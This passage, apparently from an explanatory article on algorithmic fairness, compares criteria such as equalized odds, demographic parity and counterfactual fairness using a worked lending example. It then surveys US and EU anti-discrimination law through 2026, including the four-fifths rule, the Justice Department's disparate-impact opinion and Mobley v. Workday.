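so the best score is c + g. In the second scenario, the chance is 1 / (1 + e^(−2w)), where w is wealth, so the best score is w. Hardt and colleagues give wealth the same distribution within each group as c + g has in the first scenario. Every combination of group, score and outcome is then equally common in both.

Suppose two applicants, one from each group, both score 0.5, which means a 73% chance of repaying. If the score uses language as a shortcut, the applicant from the better-off group reached 0.5 with a conduct reading of −0.5, while the other needed a reading of 1.5. If the score measures wealth, the two applicants are equally wealthy. Many people would call the first score unfair and accept the second, but an auditor who has only group, score and outcome cannot tell which the lender used.

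| | Language as a shortcut | Wealth as the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Best score | Conduct plus group, read from language | Wealth |
| Best score that satisfies equalized odds | Conduct alone | Wealth, adjusted for group |
| What the correction involves | The lender stops using group | The lender starts using group |

So the same criterion, applied to the same statistics, removes profiling in one case and introduces a form of affirmative action in the other.

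The auditor needs to know what the features mean and how they came about, because collecting more of them may not show which explanation is right. Even with conduct, language and wealth recorded for everyone, the data can satisfy w = c + g exactly, and both explanations still fit. The American evidence suggests that real repayment data mix the two scenarios. Wealth and income explain part of the racial gap, but people of different races with similar finances still repay at different rates, so a lender would probably gain some accuracy from features that reveal group.

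Ferrara proposes testing rankings for differences between people from different groups who match on the relevant features. A gap explained by education, for example, wouldn't count as bias. Somebody still has to decide which features are relevant, and the two scenarios differ in whether wealth should be one of them.

### Two working assumptions

When the data don't show why groups differ, anyone who chooses a fairness criterion has to make an assumption about the reason. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguish the qualities a decision-maker would ideally judge, such as an applicant's ability, from what it can measure, such as test scores. One common assumption, which they call "what you see is what you get", is that the measurements reflect those qualities accurately. Another, "we're all equal", is that the groups are alike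 in those qualities, whatever the measurements show.

The second assumption can be read in two ways, and the mathematics is the same for both. One is the factual claim that the groups really are alike and the measurements are wrong. The other is that the groups do differ, but for reasons outside people's control, such as the quality of the local school, so the decision-maker should treat them as if they were alike.

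If our lender's record is accurate, only the second reading is possible, because A and B do repay at different rates. Someone who supports equal selection rates then has to explain why the lender, rather than the government or somebody else, should bear the cost of correcting a real difference, because pointing to faulty data is no longer enough.

Friedler and colleagues use college admissions to show that the choice depends on the decision's purpose. A college might want to admit students with the highest achievement when they apply, admit those with the most potential at birth, or act as a social equalizer by admitting people from different classes at about the same rate. The last aim implies "we're all equal", while the first two are compatible with either assumption.

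Yeom and Tschantz say that an assumption supports a criterion if every rule that meets the criterion avoids disparity amplification and a perfect predictor can meet it. "We're all equal" supports demographic parity, because if the groups are alike, any gap in selection rates is larger than the true gap of zero. "What you see is what you get" supports equalized odds, for the reason given by the formula above.

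If a lender enforces equal selection rates when the groups truly differ, some members of the better-performing group get worse decisions than less qualified people in the other group. If the measured difference is false, a lender can satisfy equalized odds and still reproduce that difference in its decisions.

Most real cases probably fall somewhere between the extremes, so Yeom and Tschantz add a setting, α, for the share of the measured gap that is real. Their test requires the gap in selection rates to be no more than α times the measured gap in base rates. Our lender could have a gap of at most 10 points with α at 0.5 and 20 points with α at 1, so its actual gap of 25 points fails at every setting. The value of α can't be read from the data, so a regulator would have to choose it. If the regulator chose 0.5 when the whole gap was real, even a perfect predictor would be forced to make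 at least 100 mistakes among the 2,000 applicants.

*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) argues that the real disagreement in the debate about individual and group fairness is over these assumptions. Someone who trusts the measurements can use an individual criterion, comparing people by their measured features, or a group criterion, such as calibration within groups. Either kind of criterion can also be adjusted by someone who thinks a given score is harder for members of one group to get.

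The case for treating groups as if they were equal seems weaker for loans than for university places. Yeom and Tschantz note that approval can harm a borrower who later defaults, and this is true whatever caused the borrower's poverty. A cheaper loan or a grant might compensate people for past exclusion better than a loan they can't repay.

### Causal approaches to fairness

With causal methods, an analyst tries to describe how group membership leads to a decision, instead of only measuring how the two are correlated. The analyst draws a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects, for example from group to wealth and from wealth to a loan decision.

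Kusner, Loftus and colleagues proposed the best-known criterion, *counterfactual fairness*, in 2017. A decision is fair to an applicant if it would have been the same had the applicant belonged to the other group. Write D(A) for the decision an applicant would get as a member of A and D(B) for the decision as a member of B. For every applicant in B with features x, the criterion requires

P(D(A)=1 ∣ X=x, B) = P(D(B)=1 ∣ X=x, B),

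and the same for applicants in A.

Checking this takes three steps. Suppose the analyst believes that being in group A adds $10,000 to a person's savings and that the rest depends on personal traits unrelated to group. For an applicant in group B with $20,000 in savings, the analyst infers those traits, changes the group to A, and recalculates the savings as $30,000. The lender must treat this applicant like one in group A who has $30,000.

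Counterfactual fairness is a demanding standard. If the personal traits have the same distribution in both groups, a rule that depends only on them selects both groups at the same rate, so counterfactual fairness results in demographic parity. It also rules out the perfect predictor whenever group membership affects repayment. In the scenario with language as a shortcut, it would even forbid the lender from using conduct, because group affects repayment and repayment affects conduct.

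*Path-specific* criteria are more flexible. The analyst splits the total effect of group by causal route and decides which routes are acceptable. The average scores of A and B differ by 20 points. Suppose 12 points come through savings and 8 through neighbourhood. If savings are a legitimate consideration and neighbourhood isn't, the lender must remove the 8 points and can keep the 12.

The classic example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973, when the university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female ones. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most people of either sex. Whether the gap was fair depends largely on whether a difference that arises from applicants' choice of department is acceptable.

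These methods can distinguish Hardt's two scenarios, but only because the analyst adds information that the joint statistics lack. The conclusion is reliable only if the diagram is correct, but the diagram shows which claims the conclusion depends on, and researchers can test some of them. For example, the study of families who moved between counties is evidence for an arrow from childhood surroundings to repayment.

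A more basic objection is that nobody can change a person's race while keeping everything else the same. The statistician Paul Holland argued in 1986 that something can count as a cause only if it could in principle be changed. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann argued in 2019 that social differences between races are part of what makes race the category it is, rather than effects of race as a separate trait.

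An analyst who imagines a Black applicant as White has to decide what else about the applicant would change. Keeping the same parents, neighbourhood and schooling leaves out much of what race involves in the United States. But if all of those change, it is hard to say in what sense this is still the same applicant.

One approach is to change only what a decision-maker perceives. Researchers send employers applications that are identical except for the names, and compare the responses. A difference in responses is good evidence of discrimination by employers, but it can't explain why two groups have different savings.

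Maya Sen and Omar Wasow set out another reply in 2016, which is to treat race as a bundle of elements and study those that can change, such as neighbourhood. This avoids most of the objection. Researchers can estimate how growing up in another county would have changed an applicant's repayment, because some families did move. They have no comparable way to estimate the effect of being born another race, which counterfactual fairness requires when race is the group.

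## Equal treatment: applying the same rule to everyone

A lender can treat everyone equally without knowing why repayment differs between groups. It leaves group membership out of the inputs, which researchers call *fairness through unawareness* or blindness, and approves everyone whose score reaches the same threshold. Most people who ask for equal treatment want both, but a lender can do one without the other. It could use sex to calculate scores and apply the same threshold to men and women, or leave sex out of the scores and set a lower threshold for women.

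The usual argument for blindness is that people should be judged on their own record. If a bank gives a man a lower score than a woman with the same income and credit history because he is a man, it judges him by how other men have behaved. American constitutional law also tends to favor blindness. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) explains that courts review government decisions more strictly when they are explicitly based on race or sex, although courts can allow them for a strong enough reason. Blindness is also easy to check, since an auditor only has to read the list of inputs.

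A single risk threshold prevents a lender from refusing somebody while approving a riskier applicant from another group. There is also a mathematical argument for using one.

### Why a single threshold is the most profitable

*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) proves that using one threshold on an accurate score gives the decision-maker the largest benefit. The paper is about courts deciding whom to detain before trial, but the proof applies equally to our lender.

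The lender gains 1 if a borrower repays (Y = 1) and loses 3 if not (Y = 0), so a loan is worth 4Y − 3, or 4(Y − 0.75). Let X be everything the lender knows about an applicant and D(X) its decision. Its average profit per applicant is

4 × E[D(X) × (Y − 0.75)],

where E means the average over all applicants. People with the same X get the same decision, so we can replace Y with their average repayment rate, p(X), without changing the total:

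4 × E[D(X) × (p(X) − 0.75)].

The lender controls only D, and does best by setting it to 1 where p(X) is above 0.75 and to 0 elsewhere. The threshold is the same for every group because the gain and the loss are the same for every borrower.

The same reasoning applies to any subset of applicants, so 75% is also the most profitable threshold within group B alone. If the lender had money for only 400 loans, it should still rank all applicants in one list and lend from the top down.

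Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated the effects of departing from a single threshold, using records of 3,377 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Every rule they compared detained 30% of defendants. When they required equal detention rates for Black and white defendants, estimated violent crime by released defendants rose by 9%, and 17% of those detained were people the single threshold would have released. But the single threshold detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those with no later arrest for a violent crime, the rates were 32% and 14%. These figures rely on arrests, which may not reflect offending equally well in both groups, though the researchers think the problem is smaller for violent crime than for minor offences.

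The proof assumes that a mistake does the same harm whoever it affects, which isn't always true. Jailing the only carer of young children probably does more harm than jailing somebody without children. It also assumes that each decision can be judged separately, whereas a university may care about the mix of students it admits. And it counts only immediate benefits. If loans to a community that lenders have long avoided would make it richer over time, a lower threshold there could be better for society.

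The result does not support blindness, because p(X) is the chance of repayment given everything the lender knows, which can include group. Our lender loses nothing by ignoring group, because members of A and B in the same band repay at the same rate. When group does improve the predictions, a lender has to choose between a blind score and the most accurate one.

### What the other features reveal

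Leaving group membership out of the inputs often changes little. Suppose 90% of group A live in the north of a city, 90% of group B live in the south, and address is otherwise unrelated to repayment. A lender that breaks even at a 50% chance of repayment knows only where its applicants live.

| District | Applicants from A | Applicants from B | Would repay | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 900 | 100 | 540 + 40 = 580 | 58% |
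| South | 100 | 900 | 60 + 360 = 420 | 42% |

If the lender had known each applicant's group instead of their address, it would have approved everyone in A and no one in B, since the base rates are 60% and 40%. Using address, it approves everyone in the north, which includes 90% of A and 10% of B. Address is a proxy for group, even though the lender can truthfully report that it never asked about group.

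Deleting the address may not help either, because several weak proxies can combine into a strong one. Suppose each proxy matches a person's group 80% of the time and the proxies are otherwise unrelated. A majority vote of three proxies identifies the group correctly 90% of the time, and a vote of seven does so 97% of the time. A model trained to predict repayment will use such a pattern whenever it improves predictions, even if no one intended it to.

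In the extreme case, the other features determine group exactly, which researchers call a *redundant encoding*. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, show that blindness then doesn't limit the decisions a developer's rule can make. If some calculation g(x) recovers group from the features x, the developer can rewrite any rule f(x, group) as f(x, g(x)), which makes the same decisions without group as an input. Lipton and colleagues think the new rule should be as legally suspect as the original.

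Some people therefore want to ban proxies too. But Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that nearly every useful feature is correlated with group to some extent, and that some of the strongest, such as education in hiring, may be legitimate. Removing information can also do harm. When lenders refused whole neighbourhoods, they turned away residents whose own incomes and credit histories would have qualified them.

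### Closing a gap without looking at group

Some developers want a model to be blind to group membership and also to select groups at equal rates. They use group membership during training to steer the model towards equal rates, then withhold it when the model makes decisions. Lipton and colleagues call these methods *disparate learning processes* and argue that they produce group preferences indirectly, in a way that is worse than using group membership directly.

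Suppose our lender wants to narrow its 25-point gap in selection rates, and in every score band 90% of A live in the north and 90% of B live in the south. It could start approving middle-band applicants who live in the south. That adds 315 people from B and 35 from A, bringing the selection rates to 51.5% and 48.5%. But the lender still rejects 35 middle-band members of B because they live in the north, while it approves 35 members of A with the same scores because they live in the south. Its profit also falls from 390 to 40. If it could use group membership directly, it could make the rates equal with 250 extra loans, all to B, and keep a profit of 140.

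Lipton and colleagues tested an existing method of this kind on 2,000 simulated job candidates. The women averaged 5 years of experience and the men 11, and the women tended to have longer hair. Past hiring had depended only on experience. The method nearly equalized hiring rates by favouring long hair. It turned down several women with more than 12 years of experience because their hair was short, and hired some long-haired men who would not have qualified on experience.

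They then used real data on about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme at a US university. Men and women had been admitted at almost the same rate, so the researchers added bias by marking a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The blind correction switched 43 students in the test data from admission to rejection, including five women whose other features looked more typical of men. It raised the women's admission rate from 71.4% of the men's to 77.6%, the most it could achieve. With separate thresholds for men and women, the researchers raised that figure almost to 100% and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy.

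The result is general, although the hair example is artificial and five women is a small number. For any given pair of selection rates, the most accurate choice is to select the people in each group with the highest chance of success. A blind rule can match that accuracy only by making the same decisions.

These methods also reward developers for collecting features that reveal a person's group but are unrelated to the outcome, because such features make the gap easier to close. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) discusses the hair example and warns that such a system could, through the incentives it creates, worsen the injustice its developers wanted to correct.

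### When ignoring sex overstates women's risk

Blindness can also harm the group it is meant to protect. COMPAS is a commercial tool that many US courts use to rate defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Corbett-Davies and Goel looked at scores from Broward County that did not take sex into account. Fewer than 50% of the women who scored 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men who did. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5, and the difference was similar all along the scale.

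This happens because women reoffend less than men with similar criminal records, and a score that ignores sex averages their reoffending rates. If a court detained everyone who scored 7 or more, it would apply the same rule to everyone but detain women at a lower actual risk than men. If the score included sex, the court could detain fewer people, particularly women, and prevent as much crime.

Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) generalize the point in a later paper also called *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*. They find that limiting the use of characteristics like race and sex typically leads to policies that are worse than some available alternative on every goal the decision-maker has.

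How much accuracy a model loses by ignoring attributes such as race or sex depends on the data, though. When Corbett-Davies and colleagues built their own model for Broward County, adding race did not improve its predictions, so the case for using sex there doesn't apply to race. Race could improve predictions elsewhere, for example if stable housing predicted reoffending well for white defendants but poorly for Black defendants. A model that included race could then weight housing differently for each group.

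The best-known court decision on the question is *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Loomis argued that the trial court had violated his right to due process by considering a COMPAS report at sentencing, partly because Wisconsin's version of the tool took sex into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected this argument. According to the ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances*, the court reasoned that including sex makes the scores more accurate because men on average have higher rates of reoffending and violent crime. The court also found that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his sex. Loomis didn't raise an equal protection claim, so the court did not decide whether using sex would violate that constitutional guarantee, and the case supports sex-specific scores less strongly than people sometimes suggest.

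### When accuracy is not a defence

Five years earlier, Europe's highest court had reached the opposite conclusion about insurance. A 2004 EU directive barred insurers from charging individual men and women different premiums because of their sex. An exception, Article 5(2), let member states allow such differences if sex was a determining factor in the risk and the insurer had accurate statistics to prove it. Belgium used the exception, and the consumer organization Test-Achats and two individuals challenged the Belgian law.

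In *Case C‑236/09* (2011), usually called *Test-Achats*, the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down the exception because it had no time limit. Member states could have kept unequal prices indefinitely under a directive whose purpose was equal treatment. The exception became invalid on 21 December 2012, as the New Law Journal's *European Union—Equality of treatment of men and women—Insurance* (2011) records.

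Insurers could no longer use accurate statistics to justify charging men and women different prices. Car insurers, for example, had charged men more because men have more accidents. Under a single price for both sexes, careful men pay less towards other men's accidents, and women start paying for some of those accidents.

The two courts were answering different legal questions, so their decisions don't strictly conflict, but they reflect different ideas of who counts as alike. Under the Wisconsin reasoning, two defendants are alike if they pose the same risk, and the court needs to know their sex to assess that risk. Under the EU reasoning, a man and a woman are alike if they differ only in sex.

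The second view seems easier to defend for insurance than for detention. Spreading accident costs across both sexes raises some women's premiums, whereas a risk score that ignores sex could lead a court to jail a woman it would have released if it had estimated her risk correctly. The argument for using sex is weaker when sex counts against someone, as it did for Loomis. A low-risk man can fairly object that the court should find out more about him before relying on the average for men.

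### What the law allows in 2026

Laws on equal treatment mostly restrict the decision itself and leave developers more freedom while building the system. For example, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011), using sex in the calculations must not result in different premiums or benefits for individuals. Because the rule restricts the result, an insurer can still use sex to estimate its total claims. For ethnic origin, religion and health, EU data-protection law also limits when a developer may hold the data.

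In the United States, the ban on *disparate treatment* covers intentional discrimination through proxies as well as open use of a protected characteristic. The standard example of such a proxy is the literacy test, which Southern states used to keep Black citizens from voting. According to Corbett-Davies and colleagues, a public body that set different thresholds by race would probably face strict scrutiny, the most demanding test US courts apply.

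Employers may have some freedom when they design a selection method. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had thrown out the results of a promotion exam because of the race of those who passed. The ruling did not stop employers from considering how to make a test fair to all groups before anyone takes it. Lipton and colleagues think that methods that use group membership only in training fit this ruling fairly well, although a method that is formally blind to group membership could still count as disparate treatment.

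Lenders have less freedom because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids them to discriminate by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, among other grounds. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rewrote the regulation under this law in April 2026, effective 21 July. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) allows credit-scoring systems to use only one of these characteristics, age, and forbids them to count it against an elderly applicant. If A and B were races or sexes, our lender could not use them even if they improved its predictions.

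Under the new rule, a neutral feature is unlawful only if somebody designed or applied it as a proxy to intentionally help or harm people because of a protected characteristic. A model that picks up the north–south pattern by itself would therefore seem to be allowed, but a developer who chose the same feature to approve more of group B might be breaking the law.

The CFPB also removed liability for unintended unequal effects, partly because it was concerned that such liability led lenders to consider race or sex when developing their policies. And it ended an exception that had let commercial lenders offer special credit programmes to people of a particular race or sex.

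These changes may not last. One lawsuit in the District of Columbia seeks to overturn the rule (NCLC, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*). The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed another on 29 October 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

States can still hold lenders responsible for unequal effects. In September 2026 the Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block a New Jersey rule that does this, arguing that lenders could comply only by making race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

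## Equal selection rates: demographic parity and the four-fifths rule

Disputes about unequal effects usually begin with selection rates, which demographic parity requires to be equal. Auditors measure the gap as a difference or a ratio:

difference = P(D=1 ∣ A) − P(D=1 ∣ B)

ratio = P(D=1 ∣ B) / P(D=1 ∣ A), where B is the group with the lower rate.

For our lender, the two selection rates differ by 25 percentage points, and their ratio is 20/45, or 0.44. For almost fifty years, US agencies treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination in hiring, under the four-fifths rule.

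The difference between two groups' selection rates and the ratio between them can rank the same gaps in opposite orders. An employer that hires 2% of the men who apply and 1% of the women has a difference of only one point but a ratio of 0.5. A lender that approves 98% of one group and 90% of another has a difference of eight points but a ratio of 0.92. That ratio passes the four-fifths rule, although members of the second group are five times as likely to be refused.

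### What it takes to equalize the rates

The lender already approves everyone in B's top band. To reach a selection rate of 45%, it has to approve 250 more people from the middle band, half of whom would repay. To reach four-fifths of A's rate, it has to approve 160 more instead of 250.

| Whom the lender approves | Selection rate | True positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: top band | 45% | 67.5% | 90% |
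| B: top band | 20% | 45% | 90% |
| B: top band and 160 from the middle | 36% | 65% | 72% |
| B: top band and 250 from the middle | 45% | 76% | 68% |
| B: 450 people at random | 45% | 45% | 40% |

Before the 250 extra loans, repayers in B had a worse chance of a loan than repayers in A, and afterwards they have a better one. The lender could also equalize selection rates by refusing 250 people in A's top band, 225 of whom would have repaid. This would cost the lender less than lending to B's middle band but would help nobody in B.

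*Conditional demographic parity* requires equal selection rates only among people who match on a permitted feature. If that feature is the score band, the lender's original rule satisfies this criterion. The 250 extra loans violate it, because the lender then approves 71% of applicants in B's middle band and none in A's.

Whether a lender satisfies the conditional version depends on which feature the auditor permits. The lender that knew only its applicants' addresses approved 90% of A and 10% of B, yet it satisfied the conditional version for address because it treated A and B identically within each district. Anyone who uses the conditional version therefore has to explain why a difference that arises through the chosen feature is acceptable.

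### The case against demographic parity

A lender can equalize selection rates by choosing applicants in B at random. If our lender picked 450 people this way, repayers in B would have the same 45% chance of a loan as under the original rule, but 270 borrowers in B would default instead of 20. A hostile lender could then cite those defaults as a reason to avoid B. Dwork and colleagues call this a self-fulfilling prophecy.

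Hardt and colleagues add that this can happen without bad intent. A lender with little data on B can't tell good risks from bad ones in that group, so its choices there will be close to random. This is a good reason not to rely on selection rates alone. An auditor who also checked precision would notice the problem.

Hardt and colleagues also object that the criterion rules out a perfect predictor when base rates differ. This objection is harder to answer. With our two groups, any lender that meets the criterion must make at least 200 mistakes.

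### When people still defend it

The perfect predictor is an objection to demographic parity only if the recorded outcomes are right. Suppose again that the credit bureau misses a quarter of B's repayers, and that all of them are in the middle band. Then 88% of B's middle band would repay, the 250 extra loans would be profitable, and precision in B would be 89% instead of the recorded 68%. The most profitable rule would approve 55% of B, which is much closer to a selection rate of 45% than to the original 20%. But if the missing repayers were nearly all in the bottom band, the extra loans would still lose money. Because demographic parity doesn't use the recorded outcomes, it is useful when nobody trusts them, but it can't show who was wrongly refused.

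Other defenders accept the records but think that injustice caused the gap and that applicants shouldn't suffer for it. Leaving aside who should pay for a remedy, demographic parity seems poorly targeted. The extra loans go to the 250 people in B who were closest to approval, while the 450 in B's bottom band, who have probably lost most from past exclusion, get none.

The case for equal selection rates is strongest for things that people should share regardless of predictions about them. US courts require jury pools to represent a fair cross-section of the community, and nobody ranks citizens by how well they would serve. A less obvious example is advertising. In 2022 Meta settled a Justice Department lawsuit over housing adverts by agreeing to build a system that brings the mix of sex and estimated race among people who see an advert closer to the mix in the eligible audience. Seeing an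 advert doesn't commit anyone to a loan or a lease, so showing it to someone unsuited to the offer does little harm.

### From Griggs to the four-fifths rule

Selection rates entered American employment law through Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, required a high school diploma or a passing score on general aptitude tests for its better jobs. Black workers challenged the requirements in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The Supreme Court cited census figures showing that 12% of Black men and 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, a ratio of 0.35.

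The lower courts had found that the company did not intend to discriminate. The Supreme Court ruled for the workers anyway, because Duke Power had not shown that either requirement was related to the job. White employees who had never met the requirements were performing well. The ruling is the origin of *disparate impact*, the idea that a neutral rule can discriminate through its effects. The Court did not require Duke Power to hire equal shares of each group. An employer could keep a test with unequal results if it showed *business necessity*, meaning that the test measured something the job needed.

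In 1978 the EEOC and three other federal bodies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which set out how employers should check their tests. Under the four-fifths rule in Section 4D, if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, the agencies will generally treat the gap as evidence of "adverse impact", another name for disparate impact. The agencies expected an employer with such a gap to produce evidence that its test was valid.

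In questions and answers published in 1979, the agencies described the four-fifths rule as a rule of thumb for keeping their attention on serious gaps, not as a definition of discrimination. Under the Guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 may mean little if few people applied, and a ratio above 0.8 may still matter if the gap is significant in both statistical and practical terms.

Suppose an employer hires 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women. The ratio is 0.6, but if the employer had chosen eight of the 20 applicants at random, a gap at least this large in either direction would have appeared about 65% of the time. Hiring one more woman would bring the ratio to exactly 0.8. Another employer hires 50,000 of 100,000 men and 45,000 of 100,000 women. Its ratio is 0.9, yet chance could not plausibly explain the gap. Courts therefore also use significance tests, and often look for a gap of more than two or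 three standard deviations, compared with about 12 for our lender.

An employer that passes the four-fifths rule can also still face a discrimination claim. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a written exam for promotion. The state then promoted 22.9% of all the Black candidates and 13.5% of the white ones, and argued that these final rates were a defense against any complaint about the exam. The Supreme Court ruled that Title VII protects individuals, so the Black candidates who had failed could still challenge the exam, however well the state treated others in their group.

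### The three steps since 1991

The Supreme Court made these cases harder to win in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989). Most of the unskilled workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery were nonwhite, and most of the workers in better jobs were white. The Court held that this disparity was not enough. The workers had to identify the hiring practice that caused it and prove that the practice lacked a business justification.

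Congress reversed the second ruling in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which wrote disparate impact into the text of Title VII. A case now has three steps. First, the worker must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative that would serve its needs with less unequal effects.

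Title VII doesn't cover loans, but our lender's numbers can illustrate the steps. The ratio of 0.44 is enough to begin a case. The lender can reply that its score predicts repayment and that lending below the top band loses money. The critics then need to offer an alternative. Approving 160 more people from B's middle band would bring the ratio to 0.8, but the lender would lose money on those loans and would have to choose people by group. But if the credit bureau's records are missing repayments, reading every applicant's bank statements could let the lender find more good borrowers in B and make a larger profit.

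When a model combines hundreds of inputs, a worker may not be able to identify which one caused the gap. Under the 1991 Act, the court may treat the whole decision process as one practice if the worker can show that its parts can't be separated for analysis.

In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the case about the discarded promotion exam, the Supreme Court confirmed that failing the four-fifths rule is not enough to prove illegal discrimination. In New Haven, 64% of white firefighters and 37.5% of Black firefighters passed the exam for captain, a ratio of 0.59. The Court agreed that results like these were enough to start a disparate impact case. But the city would have lost such a case only if the exam wasn't job-related or if the city had refused an equally valid, less discriminatory alternative, and it had no strong evidence of either.

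### The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026

Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in *Ricci* that the Court would eventually have to decide whether disparate impact law violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. The Trump administration has taken up his argument. After an executive order in 2025, the Justice Department and the EEOC stopped using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). In February 2026 the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, asked the Justice Department whether the commission's reading of Title VII was constitutional. The department's Office of Legal Counsel replied on 9 June, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), that the reading was unconstitutional.

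The lawyers argue that nearly every job requirement affects some group differently from others, so an employer that fears liability will watch its results by race and adjust its decisions to improve them. The government may not discriminate by race without an exceptionally strong reason, and they argue that it may not pressure employers into doing so either. They add that employers often can't understand the Guidelines, which list 34 "essential" items of documentation for a study showing that a test predicts job performance.

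The Office of Legal Counsel reads Title VII more narrowly, as a way to uncover practices that are probably intentional discrimination, but does not conclude that the statute itself is void. It draws on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court read part of the Voting Rights Act in a similar way. On this reading, an employer needs to show only that a practice is a reasonable way to pursue a valid business purpose. The worker must prove that the practice itself caused the gap and that an alternative would work equally well at no greater cost. Statistics can still be one piece of evidence that an employer discriminated on purpose.

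The worry about incentives is reasonable, because a single number is easy to aim at and an employer that hires by quota may avoid an investigation. But under *Teal*, balanced hiring totals are no defence in court, and the 1991 Act also forbids employers to adjust test scores by race.

The narrower reading is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*. The Office of Legal Counsel would presume that aptitude tests and high-school graduation requirements, among other practices, are job-related, but the Supreme Court struck down both in that case. The lawyers reply that the facts of *Griggs* suggested intentional discrimination, although the trial court found none. Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race, and it introduced its new test requirement on the day Title VII took effect. But the Supreme Court accepted the trial court's finding and said that Congress was concerned with the consequences of employment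 practices as well as the motives behind them.

In the 1991 Act, Congress said it wanted to restore the meaning that "business necessity" had in *Griggs* and other cases before *Wards Cove*. It also tied the test for alternatives to the law as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before *Wards Cove* was decided. The Office of Legal Counsel still relies partly on *Wards Cove* to require that an alternative be equally effective and no more costly, although four justices had used similar language in 1988. If the Office's reading prevailed, almost any hiring model that predicted performance better than chance would probably pass the second step.

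Lucas welcomed the opinion, saying it would clarify the constitutional limits of disparate impact, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *DOJ Issues Opinion on Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026). Kalpana Kotagal, the only Democrat on the commission, had already denounced the enforcement plan under which the EEOC stopped investigating disparate-impact cases. She pointed to the growing use of AI hiring tools that can have built-in biases, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*.

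### The December vote and what remains

The EEOC rescinded the Guidelines on 8 December 2026, as WGAU's *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement for companies* (2026) reports. The vote was 2–1 and covered the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. The government's personnel office, OPM, has also removed references to the Guidelines from its federal hiring rules, citing the June opinion.

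At the same meeting, the EEOC voted to stop requiring large employers to report the race and sex of their workers each year. Lucas argued that these reports encourage people to assume that any gap results from discrimination, and give employers a reason to use illegal quotas to manage their numbers. Kotagal replied that without the data it would be harder to see whether one worker's complaint is part of a pattern. According to WGAU, she gave the example of a waste company accused of routinely rejecting qualified women as drivers. The company's reports showed one woman among about 50 employees over four years.

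The EEOC can withdraw its guidelines, but it can't repeal the 1991 disparate impact provisions of Title VII, and workers can still sue under them without the agency's support. The Justice Department's opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind judges, so Bloomberg Government warns that it doesn't make it safe for employers to stop monitoring tests and background checks. Without the guidelines, employers lose an official benchmark for deciding which gaps in selection rates need attention, but they can still calculate the same ratio and test whether chance explains the gap.

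Some states and cities go further than federal agencies now do. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 forbids employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and California adopted rules in 2025 that apply its disparate impact law to automated hiring tools. New York City requires employers that use such tools to publish the ratio of selection rates for each sex and racial group. The city sets no minimum ratio, so a low one does not itself break the law, but applicants and possible plaintiffs can see it.

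### Mobley v. Workday

The most closely watched test of disparate impact law for hiring software is *Mobley v. Workday*, which Derek Mobley filed in a federal court in California in 2023. Workday sells software that employers use to handle and screen job applications. Mobley is Black, over 40, and has anxiety and depression. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and employers rejected him every time, once less than an hour after he applied in the middle of the night. Workday denies that its software discriminates and says its customers make the hiring decisions.

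Title VII and the federal age discrimination law mainly regulate employers, so the court first had to decide whether Mobley could sue a software company. In 2024 the EEOC, then under different leadership, filed a brief supporting him. Judge Rita Lin ruled that July that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, because the employers had allegedly delegated to it some of the work of rejecting and recommending applicants. She dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims continue.

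In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 and over could join. Workday had told the court that employers used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications in the period covered. The order was preliminary, and Lin did not find that Workday had discriminated. To prove discrimination, the plaintiffs would need to compare how often the software recommended older and younger applicants, and show that the software caused any gap. Workday argued that its customers use the software too differently for one comparison to cover them all. Lin thought the applicants had enough in common to begin together, since they all said the same system had screened them.

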